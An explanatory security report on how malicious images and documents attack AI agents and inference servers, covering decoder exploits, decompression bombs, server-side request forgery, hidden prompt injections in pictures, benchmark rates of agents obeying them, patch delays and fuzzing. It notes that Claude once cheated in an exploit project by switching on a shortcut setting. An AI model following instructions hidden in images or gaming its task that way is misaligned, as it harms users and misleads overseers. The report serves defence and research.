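Before version 24.8.4, LibreOffice had a flaw that would have been useful for attacking a server like PostHog's. A link in a document could make the program send the values of environment variables to an outside server as soon as the document opened. The project disclosed the flaw in January 2025 as CVE-2024-12426. The attack needed an outgoing network connection, so a converter with no internet access would not have leaked these values.

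Font libraries can have the same kinds of memory errors as image decoders. FreeType, the font library in Android and most Linux systems, could misread a number in a variable font (one file that covers many weights and widths), reserve too little memory and write past the end. Facebook published the flaw in March 2025 as CVE-2025-27363 and said that attackers may have used it. It affected versions up to 2.13.0. Newer versions already had the fix, but many Linux distributions still shipped older ones, much as Debian later did with libheif. A program is exposed only if it loads the attacker's font, which a page renderer may do but a plain text extractor often doesn't.

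An archive can contain file paths that point outside the folder where it is being unpacked. Python's tar module has a filter meant to block such paths, but until an update in June 2025 a crafted archive could bypass it (CVE-2025-4517). An agent that unpacks a stranger's archive with that module could overwrite its own program files.

A document exposes more parsers to an attacker than a picture does, and offers more ways to succeed without corrupting memory. It also carries much of the same risk as a picture, as when FORCEDENTRY reached Apple's JBIG2 image decoder through a PDF. Images probably still reach more agents, because chat services, websites and phones all handle them constantly, while only some agents accept office files or archives. Operators can reduce the difference by converting each document to plain page images before the agent opens it. This removes the fonts, forms and scripts,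 but as with pictures, the converter is then the program at risk, so it needs the same isolation as a browser and shouldn't have access to credentials.

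## What can a malicious image do without corrupting memory?

The flaws in Tika and LibreOffice exposed private data without any memory error, and image software has similar weaknesses. An image can use up a server's memory, make a converter run commands or read files, or make a server send requests to addresses inside its operator's network. It can also give the model instructions. ASLR doesn't help against any of these attacks, because none of them requires the attacker to know a memory address.

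### Small files that become very large

An image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels has 2.5 billion pixels. At 4 bytes per pixel, it takes up 10 GB of memory once decoded, but the PNG file can be only about 10 MB. Programmers call such a file a decompression bomb.

PNG uses a compression method called DEFLATE, which replaces repeated data with short references to earlier data. zlib is the most widely used DEFLATE library, and its *Technical Details* explains that one reference takes at least 2 bits and produces at most 258 bytes, so 8 bits can produce at most 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes. At that ratio, 10 GB of data compresses to about 9.7 MB.

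The file can be even smaller if the PNG stores a black-and-white picture at 1 bit per pixel, which many programs then expand to 4 bytes per pixel. The same 2.5 billion pixels take up 312.5 MB before compression and about 300 KB after it. Go's *image/png* (2015), a bug report for the Go programming language, mentions a 50-gigapixel picture in a 6 MB file, which matches this arithmetic for 1 bit per pixel. Limiting upload size is therefore a poor defence.

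Some decoders reserve memory before they check for pixel data. A bug report to Mozilla describes a 41-byte PNG that made Firefox use more than 50 GB of memory. Its header gave a width of more than four billion pixels, about twice what the format allows, and the PNG library tried to allocate memory for a row that long.

Data other than the pixels can expand too. *Defending Libpng Applications Against Decompression Bombs* (Randers-Pehrson, 2010) describes an image whose damaged colour profile grew from about 50 KB to 60 MB. Libpng handled the expansion so inefficiently that a browser could hang for 20 minutes or more, though nobody had intended this as an attack. A new method made this step about a thousand times faster, and libpng also gained limits on how much memory such data may use.

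The usual defence is to read an image's dimensions before decoding it and reject it if it is too large. vLLM rejects images of more than 178,956,970 pixels. An image at that limit takes up about 716 MB at 4 bytes per pixel, and the 50,000 by 50,000 image is about 14 times the limit. Ten images just under the limit could still take up 7 GB if they arrived together, so the server also needs a memory limit for the whole process. An operator who expects only 12-megapixel phone photos can set the pixel limit much lower.

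Image processing needs a time limit as well as limits on image size and memory. Pillow's security guide warns that an image of permitted size can still keep a processor busy during high-quality resizing, and that some formats can use up processor time before the decoder reaches any pixels. *12.3.0*, the notes for a 2026 Pillow release, describes a PostScript image that sent the library into an endless loop, which a memory limit might never have stopped.

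Developers often limit one kind of input and miss another. vLLM's limit of 32 video frames didn't cover frames sent as separate JPEGs. For audio, vLLM checked only the compressed size, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) reports that a permitted 25 MB recording expanded to about 14.9 GB. vLLM now limits the decoded size as well as the duration, because a false sample rate could make a long recording look short. The Pillow release added missing checks for PDFs and fonts.

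According to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr*, a tiny image could also crash vLLM when it ran an Idefics3-type model, because nothing caught the resulting error. Operators therefore need a minimum image size as well as a maximum, and software that rejects a bad request without stopping the whole server.

### Converters that run commands

Some image formats work more like documents than grids of pixels. An SVG file, for example, describes shapes in XML. Both SVG and MVG, ImageMagick's own drawing format, can refer to other images, including ones at web addresses.

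ImageMagick uses outside programs, called delegates, for jobs such as downloading an image from a URL. In 2016, it wrote the delegate's command as a line of text, inserted the URL from the image file, and passed the line to the operating system's command shell. A shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another. ImageMagick didn't filter these characters properly, so a URL in an image file could contain an extra command for the server to run.

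This was the main ImageTragick flaw, CVE-2016-3714. According to *ImageMagick Is On Fire*, the ImageTragick website that publicised it, a researcher known as Stewie had reported a way to read files from a service run by the Russian company My.Com. While investigating this, Nikolay Ermishkin of Mail.Ru found the command flaw on 28 April. ImageMagick's developers released an incomplete fix two days later, and the flaw became public on 3 May. Attackers used it, but the US government did not add it to its catalogue of exploited flaws until September 2024, according to inTheWild's *CVE-2016-3714*.

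Checking file extensions didn't prevent the attack. ImageMagick's tool for identifying formats had the same flaw, so an operator who used it to screen a malicious file would trigger the attack. The website recommended checking the file's opening bytes with other software and disabling risky formats in ImageMagick's policy file. It had to revise its list of risky formats two days after the announcement. A short list of permitted formats is safer because operators don't have to identify every dangerous one.

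A later ImageMagick flaw, CVE-2022-44268, let attackers read private files on a server by uploading a PNG. PNGs can contain labelled text, and ImageMagick treated the text under one particular label as the name of a file on the server. When it resized the picture, it put that file's contents into the new image, according to Wiz's *CVE-2022-44268*. The attacker only had to upload an image, such as a profile picture, and download the resized version. The attack worked only on files that ImageMagick had permission to read, according to AttackerKB's *CVE-2022-44268*. Operators can update ImageMagick and run it under an account that can read only the uploaded picture. Removing metadata from the resized image would probably also have stopped the leak.

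### The Bing Images findings

Ten years after ImageTragick, a similar weakness affected Microsoft's Bing. XBOW, a company that sells an AI system for finding security flaws, used a crafted SVG to run commands on Bing's servers. XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images* describes two ways to deliver such a file. An attacker could upload it to Bing's "Search by Image" feature (CVE-2026-32194) or have Bing download it from a web address (CVE-2026-32191). Neither method required an account, and Microsoft rated the severity of both flaws 9.8 out of 10.

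The first clue was an error message from a server that had just downloaded a test file. XBOW's system then sent many small variations of the file and compared the responses. Bing's XML parser ignored references to outside files, but the software that drew the SVG followed links to other images. Some of ImageMagick's special image types also worked, which suggested that Bing was using ImageMagick or something compatible. The system then searched for and found a delegate that still used a command shell.

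The commands ran with the highest privileges on several Windows and Linux machines. XBOW's checking program was designed for Linux output, so it almost recorded the Windows successes as failures. XBOW says its AI ran only harmless commands and worked without human help. Microsoft credits XBOW with the discoveries, but XBOW is the only source for the claim about human help.

XBOW recommends switching off every delegate that uses a shell and refusing SVG, MVG and EPS (a PostScript image format) unless the service needs them. It also advises limiting the converter's outgoing connections. At Bing, that could have kept the commands' output from reaching XBOW, though the commands would still have run.

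Avoiding ImageMagick doesn't remove this risk. When Pillow opens an EPS file, it starts Ghostscript, a separate PostScript program that has had many serious flaws. Pillow's guide lists blocking or isolating EPS as its second recommendation, after sandboxing. Programs that remove metadata from images can be dangerous too. XBOW mentions an earlier case in which GitLab ran uploads through ExifTool, which chose a parser based on the file's contents, and an attacker could make it run their code.

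### Servers that fetch the wrong address

An inference server that accepts image URLs can usually contact machines that an outsider can't. In server-side request forgery, an attacker submits an internal URL instead of an image's, and the server may contact it on the attacker's behalf. On a cloud machine, a valuable target is the internal metadata service, which can give temporary credentials to programs on that machine. Even when the response isn't an image, an error message can reveal that a database is running at the requested address.

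The attack on Sysdig's decoy LMDeploy server was of this kind. Sysdig reports that the intruder looked for credentials and databases, tested whether the server could contact outside servers, and tried to disconnect parts of the inference system from each other. The intruder also switched between two vision models, perhaps because some models refuse suspicious requests. The server fetches the address before the model sees the result, so a refusal would not prevent the fetch.

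LMDeploy 0.12.3 blocks internal addresses. vLLM's history shows that such checks are easy to get wrong:

- In October 2025, OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) reported that vLLM fetched media without adequate limits on the host.
- vLLM then had a check that used one library to read the address and a different one to fetch it. The two could disagree about which host an oddly written address meant, so a forbidden host could pass. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* gives 0.14.1 as the first fixed version.
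- In August 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) listed a flaw in the code for one particular model, which skipped the checks entirely. It could also open files on the server's own disk. Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

A permitted website can also redirect the server to a forbidden address, so vLLM's guide suggests turning redirects off. Network rules are more dependable than checks in the program because they apply to whatever code fetches the image. Sysdig recommends letting inference servers contact only model storage and logging services. An operator who has to accept image URLs could download the images on a separate machine that has no credentials.

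Sysdig's preferred defense on Amazon's cloud is to require the newer version of Amazon's metadata service. That version requires a program to get a token before it can get credentials, and an image loader normally can't send the kind of request needed to get the token.

### Pictures that instruct the model

The simplest prompt injection in an image is readable text, such as a false note in a screenshot. An attacker can also hide the text from people. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) explains how vLLM's handling of transparent PNGs could make faint overlays visible to the model. It also notes that Pillow loads only the first frame of an animation, so the model may miss later frames that a person sees.

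Shrinking a picture can also reveal text. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. These pixels make up the entire small picture but only about 6% of the original. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps can use them to draw a message that is hard to notice at full size.

In 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* demonstrated this attack on commercial products. Most shrinking methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. Trail of Bits changed the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture so that shrinking it turned the background red but left the hidden letters black. The researchers first had to identify each product's shrinking method, using test patterns such as checkerboards and circles.

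Trail of Bits' main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. When a user uploaded an innocent-looking picture, the agent emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The agent didn't ask for permission because the Zapier setup approved every tool call automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant and several other products. Trail of Bits didn't report how often it succeeded.

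The researchers advise limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, which also helps against decompression bombs. If a service must shrink an image, it should show the user the version the model receives. This preview does little when an agent processes a mailbox overnight and nobody is likely to be watching, so requiring the user's approval for sensitive actions matters more.

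An image can carry a command without containing hidden text. Researchers at Oxford slightly changed many pixels in a picture so that it still looked ordinary but a model treated it as a command, according to Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*. They put the pattern in a desktop wallpaper, which an agent sees whenever it takes a screenshot. The pattern still worked after resizing and compression. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the team used open models. The 2025 article reported no known cases outside experiments.

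### How often do agents obey?

*MMSkillRisk* (September 2026), a benchmark, gives some of the most recent success rates. It tests "skills", which are packages of instructions, tools and example pictures that people download to teach an agent a task. The researchers hid harmful instructions in the pictures of 36 packages, for instance as a footnote or a label in a screenshot. The text in each package directed the agent to the picture but didn't mention the harmful action.

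Nine combinations of model and agent software each ran the same 108 cases in isolated environments. An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the harmful operation, such as sending out data or changing a persistent setting. A language model judged this from the record of the agent's actions and the resulting files. In the comparison condition, the agent received the same instructions as plain text, along with clean images.

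| Agent software | Model | Instructions in text | Instructions in pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 81.5% |
| Codex | Kimi-K2.6 | 32.4% | 65.7% |
| Codex | Kimi-K3 | 14.8% | 38.0% |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 13.0% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code | Kimi-K2.6 | 36.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Code | Kimi-K3 | 13.0% | 17.6% |
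| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 42.6% | 62.0% |
| All nine | | 26.7% | 43.1% |

The overall figure of 43.1% depends on which combinations the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict the rate for any particular product. The agent software made a large difference. Kimi-K3 obeyed more than twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code.

A model may rarely act on harmful instructions in images either because it doesn't follow them or because it doesn't notice them. In Claude Code, Kimi-K3 noticed the harmful instruction in 99.1% of cases but acted on it in only 17.6%. Kimi-K2.6 noticed it in 53.7% and acted on it in 50.9%, so it was protected mainly by missing the text. A model that noticed the text more often but was just as likely to follow it would presumably do worse.

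These rates overstate the risk from a lone picture sent by a stranger, because the attacker also wrote the text telling the agent to follow the picture. When the researchers restored the original text and left only the altered pictures, the rate for Kimi-K3, the only model they tested this way, fell from 38.0% to 7.4% in Codex and from 17.6% to 1.9% in Claude Code. Even 1.9% is serious for an agent that opens thousands of pictures.

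Users may not notice an attack either, because in 36.5% of cases the agent carried out the harmful action and also finished its assigned task. Five programs that scan skills for malicious content flagged between 2.8% and 11.1% of the altered packages, and each flagged a slightly larger share of the clean ones.

### Can a picture lead an agent to an exploit?

Prompt injection can also deliver a decoder exploit. For example, a web page might offer an agent a full-resolution image at another address, or an instruction inside a picture might be to convert an attachment to a different format. Downloading or converting a picture may not count as a sensitive action that needs approval.

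No one seems to have publicly demonstrated the whole chain, from an instruction in a picture to a working decoder exploit, but researchers have shown parts of it. The Oxford team's pictures could make an agent open a website of the attacker's choosing, where another picture could contain further commands, but those pictures attacked the model and not a decoder. OX Security's test on Cursor came close to the whole chain because it included an exploit, but its prompt was text and the exploit only crashed the browser.

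The chain looks feasible, since each step has worked separately. It could also bypass careful limits on the inference server. If that server accepts only JPEG and PNG, an instruction can get the agent to open an SVG with ImageMagick in its code runner, where those limits don't apply. Operators therefore need software that enforces the same format and address restrictions in every tool the agent can use, rather than relying on the model's judgement.

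## How well does patching protect?

Google's developers had a first fix for libwebp one day after Apple reported the flaw in September 2023, but other products kept shipping the old code. The patch gap is the time between a public fix in the original code and its installation in a product.

### From the source code to the running program

Take an operator who runs an inference server as a Python program in a container. A fix in an image library has to pass through several hands to get there:

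| Step | Who takes it | How it can stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the code | The library's developers | The first fix is incomplete |
| Publish a new version | The library's developers | The correction sits in the public repository |
| Backport the fix, or replace a bundled copy | Linux distributions and packages such as Pillow | Nobody recognises the change as a security fix, or it doesn't fit the old version |
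| Build a new container image | The image's publisher or the operator | The build asks for an old version or reuses stored files |
| Install the image and restart the server | The operator | The old process keeps running |

Operators can easily forget to restart programs after patching a library they use. On Linux, an update replaces the library file on disk, but a running program keeps using the version it loaded at startup. Operators may leave an inference server running for weeks because a restart interrupts service while a large model loads. A scanner that reads version numbers from the disk will then report the server as patched, even though the server still decodes images with the old code.

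### Fixes that nobody announces

A fix can stall at the second step without anyone outside the project noticing. In February 2026, Joe (2026), a contributor to the oss-security mailing list, looked for fixes for some flaws that Anthropic had described in open-source software and that seemed to have no CVE numbers. One flaw was in Ghostscript, which Pillow runs to open EPS images. The corrected code was public, but no release contained it because the latest dated from September 2025. An operator who installed every Ghostscript release immediately would still have had the flaw.

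Some developers fix a flaw without marking the change as a security fix. They may not realise the bug is dangerous, or they may hope attackers won't notice. Distributions that backport only security fixes then tend to miss the fix. This is why the forum server that Hacktron attacked lacked a libheif fix from the year before.

Hacktron argues that hiding a fix among ordinary changes worked when people had to read thousands of changes by hand, but now a model can read them all. The company's libheif research supports this, since Claude found the missing fix by comparing versions. Operators are probably now more likely than attackers to miss a silent fix.

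### How the libwebp fix spread

Google announced the flaw on 12 September 2023 as a problem in Chrome. In *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability*, Geiger and Lesiński, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare, describe finding the fix in libwebp's public repository that day and installing it themselves. The library's developers released it a day later as version 1.3.2. By then, the first fix had been public for about six days.

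Many products don't use the system's libwebp. Pillow's ready-built packages for Python contain their own copy, and GitLab's *GHSA-56pw-mpj4-fxww* (2023) lists every version before 10.0.1 as vulnerable. A server could have two copies, one from Debian and one inside Pillow, and updating Debian fixed only the first. Another Python package, pywebp, had the same problem until version 0.3.0, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Webp package*. Cloudflare writes its image services in Rust, a memory-safe language, but some Rust packages for WebP also contained the C library. Geiger and Lesiński sent fixes to the developers of those packages.

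Applications built on Electron had to wait for two updates. Electron's developers first put the fix into five release lines, listed in Veracode's *Resolving Webp Zero-day Vulnerability CVE-2023-4863*, and each application's maker then had to adopt a new version of Electron. *Incomplete disclosures by Apple and Google create huge blindspot for 0-day hunters* reports that Microsoft had already fixed its Edge browser when it confirmed that Teams and Visual Studio Code were still vulnerable, but that it gave no date for their updates. Veracode considers the risk higher in Pillow than in Electron, which has run its Chromium process in a sandbox by default since version 20.

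Container images added another delay. Security Affairs' *Watch out! CVE-2023-5129 in libwebp library affects millions applications* reports that the security company Rezilion found the vulnerable library in the latest versions of popular container images, including those for Python, Node.js, Nginx and WordPress. An operator who downloaded one of these would still have received the old code. An attacker couldn't necessarily reach the library, though, because a web server such as Nginx usually sends pictures to visitors without decoding them.

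The catalogue entries made the bundled copies harder to find, since a scanner that looked for Chrome wouldn't have flagged Pillow. Google opened a second CVE for the library itself on 25 September and withdrew it two days later as a duplicate, according to Snyk's *Critical WebP 0-day CVE-2023-4863*. The surest check was to inspect the program file. Safety CLI's *Libwebp* explains that version 1.3.2 introduced a function with a distinctive name, so a copy without that name is probably old. The check fails if the builder has stripped the names out of the file.

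Nobody seems to have measured how long the libwebp fix took to reach most of these products. Studies of the whole route are scarce, and the measured delays are mostly for single cases. Debian's libheif update came at least 220 days after the unmarked fix, and OpenCV's Python package still had the flawed FFmpeg 147 days after that flaw became public. When Hacktron checked one computer in April 2026, its copy of the chat application Discord contained Chromium 138, which was nine major versions behind, or about eight months at one release every four weeks.

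### A Chrome exploit for $2,283

Hacktron used that copy of Discord to test whether an AI model could turn public fixes into an attack. Hacktron gave Claude Opus 4.6 the list of flaws that Google had fixed since Chrome 138 and asked it to find a usable one in Chrome's V8 engine.

Claude tried 27 approaches over 22 sessions, and all of them failed. The researcher then stopped letting it choose and assigned it CVE-2026-5873, a flaw that had been reported on 25 March and had no public exploit. Working from the published code change, Claude gained control of some of V8's memory after about a day. It needed a second known flaw, also chosen by the researcher, to escape V8's inner sandbox. The full attack worked after about a week and opened the computer's calculator, the traditional harmless proof that an exploit works. Hacktron published the result on 15 April, three weeks after the first flaw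 was reported.

The models used 2.3 billion tokens (the pieces of text they read and write), which cost $2,283. The researcher also spent about 20 hours on the project and values that time at $4,000, for a total of $6,283. Google pays $10,000 for a qualifying V8 exploit. The researcher's time went mostly to noticing when Claude had stopped making progress and restarting it. Claude often guessed at memory layouts instead of checking them, and it once cheated by switching on a setting that gave the page direct access to the computer.

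Discord was an easier target than an up-to-date Chrome because its main window ran without Chrome's sandbox, so the attack needed two flaws instead of three. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the code. But the effort required for such work fell quickly. By the summer, Hacktron was using newer models and taking one to three days per target in its libheif campaign.

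### What ExploitGym measured

*ExploitGym*, a benchmark by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), measures how often agents can exploit real flaws, which a single success can't show. It contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to run code on a separate target and read a secret value there. Another AI agent checks that the first used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

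The researchers first switched off standard defences, including ASLR. They then switched the defences on and repeated only the attacks that had worked. These are the results for the four agents with the most successes among those with complete cost or defence data of interest here:

| Model | Ordinary programs, defences off → on | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
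| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

Image decoders count as ordinary programs, and in that group the best model exploited about 21% of the flaws without defences and 5% with defences such as ASLR. These defences therefore still stop most attempts. The true rates could be higher, because each agent had only one attempt and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after six hours. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 15 tasks alone, but it produced Hacktron's Chrome exploit after a week of work with a person guiding it.

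The researchers ran these tests with the companies' safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, so an attacker would need to get around the filters or use a model without them.

Newer models score much higher in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% (Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*), GPT-6 Astra later reached 42.4% (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% in November (Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026)). These results aren't comparable with the paper's, where GPT-5.5 scored about half as high as in OpenAI's test.

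Astra also scored 100% on a second benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is more relevant to the patch gap, because recent flaws are the ones operators are still patching.

### When do attackers strike?

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks them down by the time between the publication of the CVE and the first evidence of an attack:

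| First evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year after | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 29.9% |

An operator who installed every fix within a month would have patched about 61% of these flaws before the first known attack. Installing them on the day of publication would have raised that to about 77% at most. The figures cover all kinds of software. A third of the flaws were in systems for managing websites, and 28 were in AI products.

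It's less clear whether attackers are getting faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But about 200 newly published flaws came under attack within a month, nearly the same number as in 2024 and 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the share attacked by publication day at 23.6% in 2024 and about 29% in 2025, so the latest figure is a return to the 2024 level.

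Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the median time until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. That catalogue is much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two medians describe different groups of flaws and don't contradict each other.

### Should operators fix the likeliest targets first?

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. Garrity, of VulnCheck, puts the exploited share for the first half of the year at 1.4%.

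VulnCheck calculates the percentage by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The percentage fell in early 2026 even though the number of exploited flaws grew by 10%, because the number of CVEs grew by 45%. It also counts only attacks that somebody noticed. Flaws that AI tools found were no more likely to be attacked. Garrity counts 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 of them, or 1.3%.

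These figures support ranking fixes by how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw when there are too many fixes to install at once. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database has analysed flaws with known attacks first since April 2026. But a ranking based on known attacks is a poor guide for image decoders, because victims rarely notice failed attacks on them and silently fixed flaws have no catalogue entry.

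Exposure is a better criterion than reported attacks for deciding how soon to patch an agent's decoders. US government guidance recommends patching within as little as three days where there is evidence of exploitation, an attack is easy to automate, the damage would be severe or the system is open to the public. A decoder that accepts strangers' files can meet the last three conditions before anyone has reported an attack. Updating it also often takes less work than finding out whether a particular flaw matters.

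### The repair backlog

AI tools are now reporting flaws faster than developers fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some of its own findings to open-source projects and publishes a running count.

| Anthropic's dashboard | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
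| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the patched share doubled, but the backlog tripled. The May figures come from Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The published findings include memory errors in ImageMagick, LibreOffice and the image library libvips.

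Anthropic's separate public ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to developers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain the difference. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) finds that only part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up, and adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

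By either count, more than 4,000 reported flaws have no known fix, and a fix in the original code must still reach operators. Some developers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design patches, according to a report that longform.social reposted.

AI can write patches too, with mixed results. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models repair six complicated flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. OpenAI later spent $1.2 million generating patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws, or about $1,270 per flaw (*A thousand fewer paths to root*). Developers still have to review such patches before releasing them.

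### What shortens the gap

Operators can't make a library's developers release fixes faster, but they control the last steps in getting a fix onto their own systems. The most useful measure is probably to rebuild container images automatically from current packages, for instance every night. A rebuild doesn't help if the program's settings require a specific old version of Pillow, or if the build reuses stored files, as seems to have happened with OpenCV. Operators should therefore check the decoder versions inside the finished container image. A short test with ordinary pictures can catch an update that breaks something.

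The new software image provides no protection until the server runs it. An operator with several copies of a server can restart them one at a time to keep the service available, and can limit how long any process that decodes files runs before it is replaced.

Browsers need forced updates. Hacktron wants to remove the "update later" button because its exploit worked on the researcher's own Chrome, which had an update pending. An agent's browser on a server often has nobody to click to install an update. The operator can have the agent refuse to open outside pages when its browser version is more than a few weeks old.

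Accepting fewer formats reduces the number of urgent updates. A service that in September 2023 accepted only JPEG and PNG, and checked files' contents to enforce this, would not have passed WebP files to libwebp.

Developers can also prepare defences before they publish a fix. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, worked with OpenAI, Cloudflare, Wiz and others for about two months to prepare protections against two serious flaws before disclosure (OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*). Hacktron suggests that open-source projects might keep security fixes private until the finished release is out. That would remove the attackers' head start, but it would also keep outsiders like Cloudflare's engineers from installing a fix early.

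### What a patch can't do

Patching can't protect against a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. BLASTPASS worked on fully updated iPhones, and owners of the Samsung phones that LANDFALL attacked waited more than eight months for a fix. Before a fix is available, restricting the accepted image formats and limiting what a compromised decoder can access can both help, because neither requires knowing about the flaw.

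A patch doesn't remove an intruder. After updating Chromium, PostHog still had to replace the stolen credentials. An operator who patches a decoder after an attack also needs to replace every credential the process could read, and rebuild the server from a clean system image in case the attacker left something behind.

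## What does scanning find, and what does it miss?

Operators can patch only flaws that somebody has found, and only in software they know they have. Security teams use "scanning" for several kinds of search, and a clean result means something different in each.

| What the scan examines | What a finding shows | What a clean result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decoder's code, for unknown flaws | A particular error exists, often with a file that triggers it | Errors that the search didn't reach |
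| Installed software, for known flaws | A version with a published flaw seems to be present | Copies inside other packages, and flaws with no public record |
| Arriving files, for signs of an attack | The file resembles a known attack | Attacks that work in a new way |

### How fuzzing finds unknown flaws

The usual way to search a decoder for unknown flaws is fuzzing, which means testing a program with very many automatically varied inputs to find crashes. Purely random data gets nowhere, because a decoder rejects it after the first few bytes. Coverage-guided fuzzing instead starts from real files and builds on the changes that get further into the program:

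1. The tester collects some valid pictures, known as seeds.
2. The fuzzer copies one, changes a few bytes and gives the result to the decoder.
3. It records which parts of the decoder's code ran.
4. If the file made new code run, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it throws the file away.
5. If the decoder crashed, the fuzzer saves the file for a programmer to examine.

The fuzzer then goes back to step 2, often millions of times a day.

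Keeping the files that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a decoder checks for a four-byte marker. If it compares one byte at a time, each correct byte makes a little more code run, so the fuzzer can find the marker in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. If it compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct marker runs no more code than a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer has to guess among about 4.3 billion possibilities.

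A small overflow may not crash the decoder, because it can land in memory the program isn't using. Testers therefore build the decoder with AddressSanitizer, a tool that marks the memory around each block as forbidden and stops the program at the first access there. This makes the program too slow for most everyday use, but it is fast enough for testing.

Fuzzing has removed many flaws from media software. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes how two years of fuzzing FFmpeg in Google's data centres led to about a thousand fixes. Code that nobody has fuzzed can be badly flawed. Samsung added its own Qmage format to its phones in late 2014, but outside researchers recognised it as a target only at the end of 2019. Fuzzing it in January 2020 produced 5,218 distinct crashes, including hundreds of memory-corruption errors, according to Project Zero's notes (reposted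 by sec.today). Jurczyk then spent several months turning those errors into the MMS attack on Samsung phones.

### Project Zero's test of Apple's image code

Groß (2020), another Project Zero researcher, noticed that messaging apps passed pictures from incoming messages to ImageIO, Apple's image framework, to make notification thumbnails. ImageIO accepted about 25 formats. Groß fuzzed it for several weeks on a single Mac Mini, starting from about 700 pictures.

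Apple doesn't publish most of this code, so Groß couldn't build a version that recorded its own coverage. Instead, the fuzzer put a breakpoint, an instruction that interrupts the program, at the start of every block of code. The first time the decoder reached a block, the fuzzer recorded it and put the original instruction back. Each breakpoint caused only one interruption, so the decoder soon ran at nearly full speed. This method records which blocks ran but not the routes between them, so Groß expected it to find fewer flaws than a finer method.

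It still led to six reports to Apple. Three were for out-of-bounds writes in the handling of TIFF, JPEG and a texture format called PVR. The other three were for out-of-bounds reads, including one in OpenEXR, a library for high-contrast pictures. Because OpenEXR is open source, Groß could fuzz it separately. He ran the fuzzer on about 500 processor cores for two weeks and found eight more flaws, several of them out-of-bounds writes.

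The first OpenEXR crash didn't happen in the library's public version. Groß suspects that Apple was shipping an outdated copy that lacked an existing fix. Testing a library's newest source code may therefore miss bugs in the copy inside a product.

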